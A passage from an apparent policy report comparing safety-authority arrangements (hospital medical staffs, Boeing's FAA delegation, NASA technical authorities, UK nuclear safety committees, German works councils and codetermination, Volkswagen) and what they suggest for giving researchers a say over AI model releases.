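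Congress restricted self-referral for Medicare patients in 1989 but exempted doctors who owned a share of a whole hospital. In 2010 it closed that exemption to new hospitals. The case against doctor-owned hospitals is weaker than the scan figures suggest. In a 2015 *BMJ* study, Blumenthal and colleagues compared 219 of them with 1,967 other hospitals. The doctor-owned hospitals had slightly healthier patients, but quality and costs were similar overall, and they did not seem to avoid poorer patients systematically. A doctor's share in a whole hospital may be too small for one more referral to earn the doctor much.

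Employment can also distort a doctor's judgement. KFF Health News' *When The Hospital Is Boss, That's Where Doctors' Patients Go* reports a Stanford study that found doctors became much more likely to admit patients to a hospital after it bought their practices, even when the hospital was expensive and of lower quality.

On boards, the bias can be professional instead of financial. Veronesi and colleagues mention a study of five English cancer boards on which some doctors argued mainly for their own specialty.

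Peer review, in which the medical staff judges its own members, carries a different risk, because the reviewers may be competitors of the doctor under review. In Astoria, Oregon, a surgeon named Timothy Patrick turned down a partnership in the local clinic and started his own practice. Doctors from the clinic dominated the medical staff of the town's only hospital, and they began proceedings to end his privileges there. He resigned before they finished. A jury awarded him $650,000, tripled under antitrust law, and in *Patrick v. Burget* (1988) the US Supreme Court rejected the doctors' claim to immunity.

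While that case was in the courts, Congress worried that fear of lawsuits would stop honest reviewers from acting. In 1986 it passed a law that protects reviewers from damages if they reasonably believed they were improving care, made an effort to find the facts and gave the doctor a fair hearing. Courts presume they did unless the doctor proves otherwise. The law makes it easier for reviewers to remove a dangerous surgeon, but it also makes it easier for them to avoid liability when they remove a surgeon they merely find annoying.

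Hospital managers can misuse the process too. Mark Fahlen, a kidney specialist in California, complained repeatedly about nurses who he thought were putting patients at risk. The hospital moved to end his privileges. A panel of doctors heard the evidence and sided with him, but the board overruled it. He sued for retaliation, and in 2014 the California Supreme Court ruled that he could proceed without first getting the board's decision overturned. The court did not decide whether he was right about the hospital's motives, but his case shows that a favourable finding by fellow doctors gives little protection if the board can overrule it.

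### The Bristol Royal Infirmary

Doctors were in charge of the Bristol Royal Infirmary during one of the worst failures of medical self-government in modern Britain. A public inquiry chaired by Ian Kennedy, a professor of health law, estimated in 2001 that 30 to 35 more children under the age of one died after open-heart surgery there between 1991 and 1995 than would have died at a typical unit.

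Two surgeons did the operations. One of them, James Wisheart, was also the trust's medical director for part of that period, so a colleague worried about the surgery would ordinarily have had to raise the concern with one of the surgeons. Wisheart's superior, the chief executive John Roylance, was also a doctor and believed that clinicians should sort out clinical matters. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist, began raising concerns in 1990 and gathered his own figures on the deaths. In January 1995 the clinicians met to discuss whether to operate the next day on Joshua Loveday, who was 18 months old. Bolsin objected, but his colleagues decided to proceed, and the boy died.

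A study that counted doctors in top posts would have ranked Bristol among the better-governed hospitals. Bristol had plenty of experts, and at least one saw the problem early, but nobody with power over the unit was both able to interpret the figures and willing to act on them. Kennedy's report described a "club culture" in which too much depended on belonging to the inner circle.

The General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, found Wisheart, Roylance and the other surgeon, Janardan Dhasmana, guilty of serious professional misconduct in 1998. It struck Wisheart and Roylance off the medical register. Roylance had not operated on anybody, and he appealed, arguing that he had been acting as a manager. The judges ruled that he still had a doctor's duty to protect patients while he ran the hospital.

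### What carries over to other experts

Some of these findings apply beyond medicine. Chile's results suggest that experts should learn to manage before they run an organization, and a company could arrange that training for its researchers fairly cheaply. The English and American studies suggest that having several experts in senior roles may matter more than having one at the very top. That suits an AI company, which is more likely to give a researcher a board seat than to make her chief executive. The Bristol case is a reason to keep whoever hears safety complaints separate from the work in question. At an AI company, that would rule out a head of safety who had also led the model's training. American hearing rules similarly exclude rivals, and a company with competing research teams could copy them.

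Other parts of the hospital model depend on institutions that AI research doesn't have. A doctor gets her licence from a public body, which also holds her to a code of conduct that no hospital can waive. The code gives her a reason to refuse an order without sounding disloyal to her boss, and the public body can punish her if she abuses her position. Nobody needs a licence to train or test an AI model. If a researcher approved a release that she knew to be dangerous, no professional body could punish her as the General Medical Council punished Roylance.

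A researcher at an AI company depends more on her employer than a doctor on a traditional American medical staff depends on a hospital. The doctor brings her own patients, and if she falls out with one hospital she can often treat them at another, at least if she has no damaging entry in the national database. A researcher who leaves an AI company loses access to its unreleased models the same day, and with it most of what made her opinion valuable.

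Hospitals also produce data on patient outcomes, which can be used to check the experts' judgment. Bolsin could count deaths and compare them with the record elsewhere, and Muñoz and Otero could do the same across 182 hospitals. A frontier AI developer makes only a few big releases a year, and the disasters that most worry its safety researchers may never have happened. A safety team could therefore be too lax or too cautious for years without anyone being able to detect the mistake from a figure like Bristol's death rate.

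## What happens when a company's own engineers hold safety authority?

Engineers with safety authority are usually less independent than doctors on a traditional American medical staff, because they are paid by the organization whose work they judge, as an AI researcher would be. Investigators and regulators have described three such arrangements in detail. At Boeing, employees approve aircraft designs on the government's behalf. At NASA, the US space agency, engineers outside a programme check its safety. NASA is not a company, but its engineers face much the same pressures. British nuclear operators must consult a safety committee that includes some of their own staff.

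### Boeing employees who certify for the government

A new airliner can't carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check every part, and since the 1920s Congress has allowed the government to delegate some of the checking. The FAA granted separate delegations to Boeing's commercial and defence businesses in 2009 and approved combining them into a single system in 2019. The approval of a single item usually goes like this:

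1. Boeing picks one of its engineers for its certification unit, which has more than 1,000 members. Since 2022 the FAA has had to approve each new member.
2. A Boeing design team prepares tests and calculations to show that, say, a wing part meets a particular regulation.
3. The unit member checks them for the FAA. In that role she is legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it.
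4. If she agrees that the part complies, she approves it. If she doesn't, the team has to change the design or produce better evidence.
5. Boeing can take a dispute to the FAA, whose engineers oversee the unit. FAA managers can overrule both the unit member and those engineers.

This is a strong consent right because silence never counts as approval. But it covers only the item the engineer is reviewing, and that limit was part of the problem with the 737 MAX.

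Two Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a single faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), conducted by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, found that Boeing had never presented MCAS for certification as one complete function. The Boeing employees who approved designs on the FAA's behalf could therefore approve parts of MCAS without anyone evaluating the full system.

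The US House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX crashes describes a Boeing engineer asking in 2015 whether the flight-control software MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In an earlier simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software misfired, and he called the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee found several cases in which Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA kept important information from the agency. Some of them had raised a concern inside Boeing but didn't take it to the FAA when the company failed to fix the design.

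Surveys suggest why an engineer might hold back. Boeing surveyed its unit members in November 2016, a few months before the FAA certified the MAX. Of those who answered, 39% had perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2021 the FAA questioned 32 members, and about a third described pressure or obstacles to speaking openly with the agency. The second sample is tiny, and neither survey shows that anyone approved a design they thought unsafe. The safety record of US airlines also counts in favour of delegation. From early 2009 to early 2025, they had no accident that killed more than one passenger, while flying many planes that company employees had helped to certify.

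In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It gave the FAA a say in choosing new unit members and made it illegal for supervisors at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with their work. It also ordered a review by outside experts. They interviewed more than 250 people at Boeing and the FAA and published their findings in February 2024 as the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*.

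In 2021, Boeing separated the unit's management from the design engineers and business units. The FAA panel found that this reorganization had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but was unfinished. Some engineers had little contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, and the company's written procedures still described the old structure. Unit members doubted that they could report concerns without retaliation, and some employees did not believe that the reporting system was anonymous. When the panel asked for figures on whether the measures to protect unit members were working, Boeing could not provide any.

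The protections had also made ordinary engineering conversation harder. Unit members and their colleagues hesitated to work through compliance problems together, because a heated discussion could look like interference. FAA staff sometimes asked unit members to report on matters outside their role, which probably made their colleagues less willing to trust them.

The panel also heard of disputes that Boeing had settled directly with FAA managers, who overruled the unit member and the FAA's own engineers without consulting them. Protecting engineers from their employer does little good if the employer can get the regulator's managers to overrule them.

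The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations in a short statement, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). In 2025 it renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years from June, and in September it let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX and 787 jets. It had taken that power away in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787.

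That same September, the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed a unit member to sign off on a 737 MAX in time for delivery, although the member had decided the plane did not meet the standards. If the allegation is right, this happened well after the new law and the reorganization.

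### NASA from Challenger to Starliner

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, came close to stopping the launch of Challenger. NASA wanted the company's written agreement before launching, and the forecast was for freezing weather. The engineers feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber rings that sealed the boosters' joints, and in a conference call they recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at any earlier launch.

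One NASA manager replied that the recommendation appalled him. Another asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April to launch. Neither gave an order. Thiokol's managers asked for a few minutes in private, during which two engineers repeated their objections. The general manager then told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Four managers decided without polling the engineers, and the company agreed to the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff the next morning, killing all seven people aboard.

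The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves "to accommodate a major customer". It also found that the NASA officials who made the final decision to launch had not known of the engineers' objections. The right to consent to the launch belonged to Thiokol as a company, so its managers could exercise it. The engineers had only a right to be heard, and that right did not extend to the officials one level up who made the final decision.

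Their evidence was not overwhelming. Seals had also leaked on a warm day, and the engineers could not show exactly how temperature mattered. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to accept damage to the seals as normal, and that the managers that night were following their usual rules.

In January 2003, foam from the fuel tank struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but the mission's managers refused. Columbia broke up on its return, killing all seven people aboard. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's safety staff were funded by the programmes they were checking. It called for an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters, that would have no responsibility for cost or schedule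 and would alone be able to grant exceptions to technical requirements.

NASA divided the job among several offices instead of creating a single one. Officials outside each programme now appoint and fund its technical authorities for engineering, safety and health. Before a programme can fly with a remaining risk to people, these authorities must agree that the risk is acceptable, the astronauts or their representatives must consent to it, and the programme's manager must formally accept it.

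An engineer who still disagrees with a decision can file a formal dissent, under rules that NASA had in place by 2007:

1. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and reasons, and what each recommends.
2. They present this jointly to the next level of management, both in the programme and in the technical authority's separate chain.
3. If those managers can't settle the matter, it moves up again, if necessary to the head of NASA.
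4. The programme may carry on at its own risk in the meantime, but must tell the higher managers that it is doing so.

The last rule means that an engineer's dissent gets her a hearing above her own bosses, which Thiokol's engineers never had, but it does not put the work on hold.

In June 2024, five thrusters failed as Boeing's Starliner capsule approached the International Space Station on its first flight with a crew. The two astronauts docked safely, and NASA spent the summer arguing internally and with Boeing about whether they should return in the capsule. A NASA investigation published in February 2026 drew on 66 interviews to describe that argument. The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes interviewees who remembered yelling in meetings, and one who said holding an opposing position felt like "pushing a rock uphill".

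The investigators also found that overlapping roles had left it unclear who had the authority to decide, and they reported a perception that leaders of the programme and of Boeing dismissed dissenting views (SpaceQ, 2026). Roulette reported for Reuters that one official complained there was no clear path for resolving conflict between the teams. This is odd because NASA has a written dissent procedure, but that procedure may have been designed for disputes inside the agency, whereas many of these arguments were with a contractor.

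Roulette also describes NASA officials as reluctant to challenge Boeing because they worried that the company would leave the programme, and NASA wanted two companies able to carry its astronauts. In 1986, by contrast, Thiokol's managers had given way to please NASA, their customer.

The sceptics still won, and NASA brought Starliner home empty that September. The astronauts returned on a SpaceX capsule the following March. During Starliner's descent another thruster failed, leaving a single backup for one direction of control. The investigators said that losing that backup too would have killed any crew aboard.

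It probably helped that people outside the programme could withhold their agreement. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's outside safety panel, said that officials from Boeing and the programme had signalled that they expected the crew to return on Starliner, while other parts of NASA disagreed (*Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*). Interviews held after a failed flight may exaggerate how bad the meetings were. Even so, NASA seems to have reached the right decision slowly and in a way that was very hard on the people who argued for it.

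### Advice that a nuclear operator can't quietly reject

British nuclear operators hold a site licence with 36 standard conditions. The thirteenth requires them to have a nuclear safety committee, which has no power to stop anything. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)*, reissued in March 2026, sets out the condition's text and what inspectors should look for.

The operator appoints at least seven members to the committee, and at least one must be independent of its operations. Five members, including an independent one, have to attend each meeting. An independent member may not benefit from the operator except through her fee, which rules out employees, directors and contractors. Most of the others can be employees. The operator has to drop any member the regulator objects to, and it can't change the committee's terms of reference without the regulator's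 approval.

A typical case runs as follows:

1. The operator refers a matter to the committee, such as a safety case or a major modification to a plant. The regulator can add matters to the list.
2. The committee discusses it at a formal meeting and may advise the operator to reject the proposal.
3. Within 14 days the operator sends the regulator a full record of the meeting.
4. Senior managers or the board decide whether to follow the advice.
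5. If they intend to reject any of it, the operator must notify the regulator as soon as practicable, with reasons. It must also explain itself to the committee's chair.

This is a notified override, like the one British ministers use to spend money against a civil servant's advice. The nuclear version is stronger because the operator must notify the regulator when it intends to reject the advice, which may leave the regulator time to act. Another licence condition lets the regulator order the operator to shut a plant down.

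ONR doesn't want operators to ask the committee for approval, because that could undermine the committee's advisory role. This is sensible, since a committee that had approved a modification would share responsibility for it and might find it awkward to criticise it later.

The weak point is the definition of advice. Under guidance from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, a comment counts as advice only if ignoring it could significantly harm nuclear safety or break a licence condition. The operator can reject any other comment without telling the regulator, so the way the minutes describe a concern can affect whether the regulator learns that it was rejected.

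An inspection in January 2024 found a mild form of this problem. ONR's *EDF NGL Corporate and Fleetwide* (2024) reports on the inspection, which examined the committee at the company that runs Britain's working nuclear power stations. The inspector saw open and robust challenge, prompt records and a system that tracked formal advice up to the board, and gave the top rating of green. But the minutes did not always make clear whether the company had asked for advice or was only informing the committee, or what advice the members had given. The regulator opened a low-level issue to follow the company's plans for clearer minutes.

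One good inspection is weak evidence, and ONR warns that compliance with the condition does not necessarily make a committee effective. There seems to be no public count of how often operators reject advice. If they rarely do, it may be because the duty to notify makes them take the committee seriously, or equally because members tone down advice they expect managers to reject.

### Pressure without an order

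Schedules alone put pressure on engineers in these cases, where hardly anyone ordered them to call something safe. In the five years before Starliner's crewed flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date, because the date kept slipping a little at a time. The investigators blamed this for stress, fatigue and lost trust, and found that it had also limited work to reduce risk. Before the Columbia accident, NASA managers had a screensaver that counted down to the deadline for a part of the space station. An engineer who asks for more time under such a schedule is asking all her colleagues to miss a date they have worked towards for months.

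The Columbia board recommended giving safety decisions to people who were not responsible for meeting the launch date. NASA followed this advice only in part, but the Starliner decision suggests that it helps. Frequent short delays may do more damage than one long one because they keep everyone always close to a launch.

A second kind of pressure comes from reversing the burden of proof, so that engineers lose the argument when there is too little evidence to prove either side. NASA normally expected a contractor to show that its rocket was safe to fly. Lund told the Challenger commission that his team had instead ended up trying to prove that the booster would fail, and could not. The Columbia engineers were in a similar position. Managers wanted evidence of a serious problem before they would ask for photographs, but the engineers needed the photographs to get that evidence. During the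 Starliner debate, too, some people felt that NASA had to show that the capsule was unsafe.

A rule that sets a safe default can prevent this. Precourt argued that NASA should have ruled out a crewed return on Starliner "unless and until" engineers could ensure that the failures would not recur on the way down. His panel believes that formally declaring a mishap soon after docking would have made it clearer who was in charge. SpaceQ reports that the panel has asked NASA to make such declarations mandatory after any event that affects the safety of a crew or spacecraft. An automatic rule doesn't depend on a junior engineer being brave enough to invoke it. Boeing's approvals already have a safe default, but it covers only questions that the regulations require someone to answer, and they did not require anyone to answer the most important one about MCAS.

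Pay and promotion put pressure on engineers more slowly. The FAA panel found that unit members' regular supervisors, who influence their pay and careers, also took part in the yearly audits of their certification work. Managers with power over pay might also have to investigate safety reports from their own chain of command. NASA made a similar mistake when it initially let the Starliner programme investigate its own flight. NASA's new administrator called that decision inconsistent with the agency's safety culture, according to Wattles in *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a ‘Type A mishap’*.

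Executives' own incentives were no counterweight at Boeing, where product safety accounted for only about 4% of the annual bonus for 2022.

Pressure on engineers who hold safety authority is hard to prove, as a dispute that the engineers' union at Boeing made public in April 2024 shows. According to the union, two unit members insisted in 2022 that Boeing redo some analysis for the 777 and 787 to follow new FAA guidance. Managers objected to the cost and delay, but the FAA backed the engineers and Boeing redid the work. The union said both engineers then got poor performance reviews, which it called retaliation. It went to the National Labor Relations Board to get Boeing's internal investigation. Boeing said its investigators had found no evidence of retaliation or interference.

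A bad performance review can have many causes, so an outsider can't easily tell whether a manager is hiding retaliation in one or an engineer wrongly suspects it. Whistleblower law usually leaves the two sides to argue about motive afterwards. The panel suggested that Boeing and the FAA consider removing supervisors outside the unit from the yearly audit, and that Boeing make its investigations more independent of managers. There would be much less to argue about if managers also had no say over the pay of engineers who review their projects.

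## What do works councils and employee directors change?

German law gives employees power because they work at the company, whereas Boeing and NASA give engineers safety authority because of their expertise. Works councils represent employees in dealings with management over working life. Under board-level codetermination, employees also hold some seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the company's executives. Economists have studied both arrangements for decades, so there is much better evidence on how they affect pay, jobs and productivity than on the effects of engineers' safety powers. There is almost no evidence on how works councils or employee directors affect product safety.

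### How a works council gets its way

Germany's *Works Constitution Act* (2001), which the Federal Ministry of Justice publishes in English, lets employees elect a council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff. Nobody has to set one up, but three employees or a union can start the process. Elections take place every four years by secret ballot, and a site with 1,200 voters elects a 15-member council.

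Management must give the council comprehensive information in good time. In companies with more than 100 permanent employees, the council also appoints a finance committee, which meets monthly to question management about subjects such as production, investment and takeovers. Management can withhold documents that would put trade secrets at risk. The committee might discuss an AI model's release, but it could only give its opinion.

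The employer needs the council's consent on a list of matters close to employees' daily lives, including working hours, the principles for setting pay, accident prevention and technology that monitors staff. If the two sides can't agree, either can call in a conciliation committee. Each side names the same number of members, and the two sides agree on a neutral chair or have the labour court appoint one. The chair votes only in a second round, which is held if the first vote is tied. The result binds both sides, and the employer pays for the procedure.

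This kind of arbitration would suit a dispute over safety tests quite well, because neither side can win by refusing to talk. It would need a deadline and a chair who understood the tests. German law requires the committee to act without delay but sets no time limit, which would be a problem with a launch nine days away.

The Act also requires employers to tell the council about plans to use AI in working procedures. Councils can normally bring in an outside expert only where their duties require one, and employers can dispute that need. But when a council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, the law treats an expert as necessary, though the council and employer must still agree on the details.

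These rules protect staff from AI that their employer uses, but they don't protect the public from AI that it sells. At an AI company the same model could be both, since the company may use a new model internally before releasing it. A council could then ask an expert to examine the model early and could refuse consent if the company wanted to use it to monitor employees' performance, but the council would have no comparable right over the release.

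Council members have unusually strong job protection. A separate law rules out ordinary dismissal during their term and for a year afterwards. To dismiss a member for serious misconduct, the employer needs the council's consent or a labour court ruling. The Act also makes it a crime to harm or favour a member because of their office. Members must keep trade secrets and can face up to a year in prison for revealing one. They may discuss confidential matters with the employee directors, but the Act gives them no general right to report concerns about a product to a regulator.

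### The board, and the seat for senior staff

The *Drittelbeteiligungsgesetz* (2004), or One-Third Participation Act, gives employees a third of the seats on the supervisory board in most companies with more than 500 staff. Above 2,000 staff, the *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (1976) raises this to half. The board then has 12, 16 or 20 members, depending on workforce size, and unions hold two or three of the employees' seats.

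Employees with half the seats still have less power than shareholders. Electing a chair takes two-thirds of the board, and if nobody gets that many votes, the shareholders' side picks the chair and the employees' side picks the deputy. When the board ties twice on the same question, the chair gets a second vote, so shareholders can win any ordinary vote on which the two sides split evenly. Employees can still force several rounds of voting. Appointing an executive initially requires a two-thirds majority, and if that fails, a small committee with members from both sides has up to a month to propose a candidate. The chair can break a tie only after another failed vote.

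Companies that directly and mainly pursue scientific, educational or charitable aims are exempt. A nonprofit AI laboratory might qualify, but a company that sells access to its models would probably struggle to argue that its main aim is science.

One employee seat must go to a member of the "executive staff", which is the closest precedent for a board seat held by a senior researcher. This group includes people who can hire and fire on their own authority, and also people whose work is important to the company's development, requires special knowledge and gives them substantial influence on decisions. A head of research who shapes what the company builds would probably count, but a researcher who runs safety tests and writes up the results probably would not.

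Executive staff can't vote for the works council or sit on it. The usual reason is that they act for the employer, so with them on the council the employer would partly be negotiating with itself. They can elect their own committee, as the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Works constitution in Germany* explains, but it has only information and consultation rights.

The executive staff choose two candidates for their board seat by secret ballot, and the wider workforce, or its elected delegates, then chooses between them. An AI company could copy this fairly easily. Researchers would choose two candidates who understood the technology, and the final vote would give other employees some protection against a candidate who cared only about research. However, the seat is only one of at least 12, and its holder may side with management. On a board of 12, that would turn a 6–6 tie into a 7–5 win for the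 shareholders without the chair needing to cast a second vote.

The holder of the senior staff seat is also easier to remove than other employee directors. The 1976 Act forbids a company to disadvantage employee directors because of their board work, but it doesn't give them the special protection from dismissal that works council members have. Many employee directors have that protection because they also sit on the works council. Senior staff can't sit on it, and anyone who holds a board seat as an employee loses it on leaving the company. A company that copied the seat for its researchers would need to add protection from dismissal. Otherwise management could remove a director by firing her, and she would have to prove the reason in court.

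### Why companies grant less power than would be best

Freeman and Lazear (1995), in *An Economic Analysis of Works Councils*, explained why companies often don't set up councils unless the law requires it, even if councils are useful. In their model, giving employees some power raises the total value the firm creates, because managers learn things they would otherwise miss. Giving employees too much power lowers the total again, because management loses control of decisions. But the employees' share of the total keeps rising as they gain power, because power helps them bargain. The figures below are invented.

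| Council's power | Total value | Employees' share | Employees get | Owners get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 |
| Information | 110 | 25% | 27.5 | 82.5 |
| Consultation | 115 | 32% | 36.8 | 78.2 |
| Consent on some matters | 120 | 40% | 48 | 72 |
| Consent on everything | 105 | 50% | 52.5 | 52.5 |

The best arrangement overall is consent on some matters, but the owners would stop at information and the employees would ask for consent on everything. If running a council costs 4, the owners would not even grant information, because their three-quarters share of 106 would be 79.5, less than the 80 they get with no council. In general, owners stop adding to a council's power while the total is still rising, and employees would keep adding to it after the total has begun to fall. Freeman and Lazear conclude that the law has to require councils, though they leave open whether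 politicians would give them the right amount of power.

American history fits the model. In the 1920s many US companies voluntarily set up councils, which at their peak covered about 10% of the workforce in manufacturing, mining, transport and utilities. The councils could advise but could not see the company's accounts. Most companies later abandoned them, and when business got worse many withdrew the councils' limited powers and cut pay and jobs unilaterally. An AI company that gives its researchers a say through internal policy could take it back just as easily, and would be most tempted to do so when a competitor was ahead.

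For AI safety the gap is probably larger than in the model, because the total in the table includes only what owners and employees receive. If a dangerous AI system harmed the public, most of the loss would fall on people outside the company, so neither owners nor employees would have enough reason to prevent it. Researchers might then want too much power over matters that affect their own pay and projects, and too little over risks to everybody else.

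Freeman and Lazear also looked at delay, which nearly every manager interviewed for their project named as a major drawback of consultation. They compare it to a football team that can huddle and run one play, or skip the huddle and run two. The huddle is worthwhile if it raises the chance of scoring on a play from 29% to 50%, because two plays at 29% each give a slightly less than 50% chance of scoring at least once. But huddling helps only if each player knows something relevant that the other doesn't. A safety researcher and a head of product usually meet that condition, because the researcher understands the tests and the head of product understands the market.

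Two of their warnings apply to an elected researchers' council. People with minority views, or who dislike their jobs, are the most likely to stand for election, so a small clique could end up in control. Choosing members at random, like a jury, would help, though such members would have less reason to find out what their colleagues think. Councils also bargain with their powers. German managers described councils that gave up their say over holiday dates for extra pay or benefits. Industry-wide pay agreements limit such deals in Germany, but AI companies set pay themselves, so a researchers' council whose consent was required for a launch could be tempted to give it in exchange for something its members wanted.

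### What the studies found

A German reform in 1994 makes it unusually easy to isolate the effect of employee board seats. Until then, every stock corporation had to give employees a third of the seats on its supervisory board, whatever its size, unless one family owned all of it. A last-minute political compromise ended this requirement for companies founded from 10 August 1994 but kept it for existing ones. Similar companies founded a few months apart were therefore permanently subject to different rules. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compares companies founded in the two years before the cutoff with those founded in the two years after. It finds no sign that founders chose their dates to avoid the rule.

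Companies with employee directors paid 0.4% to 2.3% more, depending on the method, but these differences were too small to distinguish from zero. The main comparisons ruled out an effect above 4%. Value added per worker was 2% to 8% higher, but the margin of error was so wide that the true effect could be zero or negative.

Jäger and colleagues also estimated that companies with employee directors had at least 50% more fixed assets per worker. This contradicts a 1979 prediction by the economists Jensen and Meckling, who argued that employees with a say in control would take so much of a firm's income that nobody would want to invest in it. The investment estimates are also imprecise, and some of the extra assets may reflect managers expanding their companies for their own power or status. But the estimates are hard to reconcile with the idea that employee directors deprive a company of capital.

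The Finnish reform is closer to giving researchers an advisory role. From 1991, employees in firms with at least 150 staff had a right to be represented in management or on a board. If negotiations with the employer failed, they could claim 20% of the seats on one of these bodies. In practice, most could express their views but had little power over decisions. In a 1992 survey, fewer than 2% of the representatives on management teams could vote. In *Voice at Work*, Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2025) sorted firms by whether they had been above or below 150 employees in 1988 and followed both groups through the reform.

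Output per worker rose by about 7% in the larger firms relative to the smaller ones. The share of employees who lost their jobs and did not move to another fell by about two percentage points, or 14%. Finland was in a deep recession, so the effect on layoffs might be weaker in normal times. Employees did not become noticeably less likely to leave for another job, and sickness absence and profit margins stayed the same.

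The productivity gain suggests that information alone can be valuable. But when Harju and colleagues surveyed 111 Finnish representatives in 2020, fewer than 5% thought they could influence strategic decisions such as what to produce or where to invest. A researcher in a similar position might help her company test its models more efficiently and still have no effect on the launch date. Employees in about 45% of the firms covered have no such representation at all, mostly because the employer opposed it and won, according to a VoxEU column on the research, *Worker representation, worker welfare and firm performance*.

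In Norway, Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues (2020) found that people earn more, and have steadier earnings, at firms with employee directors. But as with doctor-led hospitals, these firms differ from others in other ways too, and they tend to be larger and more unionised. Among firms of similar size and union membership, having employee directors made little or no difference to the level or steadiness of earnings.

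Older research was more negative. Gorton and Schmid (2004) found that large German companies where employees held half the board seats traded at a 31% discount to those where they held a third. But the two groups fall on either side of the 2,000-employee line, and companies of different sizes can differ in many other ways. A share price also measures only what the owners get. In the table above, moving from information to consent on some matters lowers the owners' return by 13% while raising the total by 9%, so a discount alone can't show that the company as a whole is worse off. Fauver and Fuerst (2006) concluded, also from German share prices, that a moderate number of employee directors could raise a company's value, especially in industries that need a lot of coordination.

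*What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2022) reviewed the research and found that codetermination had either no effect or small positive effects on employees and firms. It also compared countries before and after codetermination reforms between the 1960s and the 2010s, and found no effect on the economy or on the quality of labour relations.

### Why the effects are small, and what nobody measured

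Jäger, Noy and Schoefer offer three explanations for the small effects. The laws give employees little authority, managers and staff in countries with such laws already cooperated a lot informally, and unions and collective bargaining may already do much of what an employee director could do. The first explanation fits the German reform best, because employees with a third of the seats lose any vote on which the shareholders are united. German boards reportedly decide most things unanimously, which may mean that employee directors win concessions before the vote or seldom resist.

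The studies can't distinguish between these explanations, which have different implications for an AI company. If weak authority is the reason, a stronger power such as a hold would do more. If the reason is that employees already had other ways to be heard, even a weak power might matter at a company without a union or works council.

The German comparison also covers mostly small companies, as fewer than 7% of those founded after the reform ever reached 500 employees. It is weak evidence about a company that makes a few enormous decisions a year.

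Product safety is the largest gap in this research. The studies measured pay, layoffs, investment, profits and share prices, but none counted recalls, dangerous defects or hidden test results. The Finnish study included sickness absence, which reflects workplace safety rather than product safety. Effects on product safety would be hard to measure because serious failures are rare. If an employee director prevented one disaster every 30 years at one company in a hundred, that could easily justify the seat, but it would hardly change average productivity.

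### Volkswagen

With so little data on product safety, the best available test is a single company, Volkswagen, where employees have more power than the 1976 Act requires. Their representatives hold ten of the twenty seats on the supervisory board. The state of Lower Saxony, which has a fifth of the votes and a strong interest in local jobs, names two of the shareholders' ten directors. A special law also requires two-thirds of the board to approve building or moving a factory, so the employee directors alone can block such a plan.

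In 2005 it emerged that Volkswagen managers had been corrupting the works council. Klaus Volkert, who led the council and sat on the supervisory board, had received almost €2 million in secret bonuses over about a decade. The company had also paid for council members' luxury trips and for prostitutes. Peter Hartz, the personnel director, pleaded guilty in 2007 and received a two-year suspended sentence and a fine. A court sentenced Volkert to two years and nine months in prison in 2008.

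The convictions did not depend on showing that the money had changed any particular decision. It may well have made Volkert easier to deal with, but that is an inference. The Works Constitution Act makes it a crime to favour a council member, but prosecutors can act only if the employer, the works council or another body with a stake in the workplace, such as a union, asks them to. This is a weakness because when the employer pays and the council's leader accepts, the two parties best placed to complain have strong reasons not to.

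The diesel fraud became public in September 2015, when US regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting cars with software that recognised an emissions test. The software reduced pollution during the test and let it rise on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had it. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to crimes in the United States and agreed to a statement of facts. According to that statement, engineers objected to the software in 2006 and took the matter to a senior manager, who decided to go ahead and told them, in substance, not to get caught.

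Some of the company's technical staff recognised the problem about nine years before the public did. Prosecutors later charged executives and engineers over the fraud but no employee directors, and there is no public evidence that the employee directors knew about the software. Five months before the scandal became public, works council leader Bernd Osterloh helped chief executive Martin Winterkorn survive the board chairman's attempt to push him out. After the scandal broke, Osterloh told employees that the company needed a culture in which people could bring problems to their superiors and argue with them.

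Whether employee power made the fraud more likely is a matter of interpretation. Elson, Ferrere and Goossen argued in *The Bug at Volkswagen* (2015) that it did, because directors whose main concern was jobs had little reason to monitor management closely. Employee directors did have an incentive not to press management, since selling more diesel cars meant more work for the people who had elected them, and questioning the cars' emissions would have put those people's jobs at risk.

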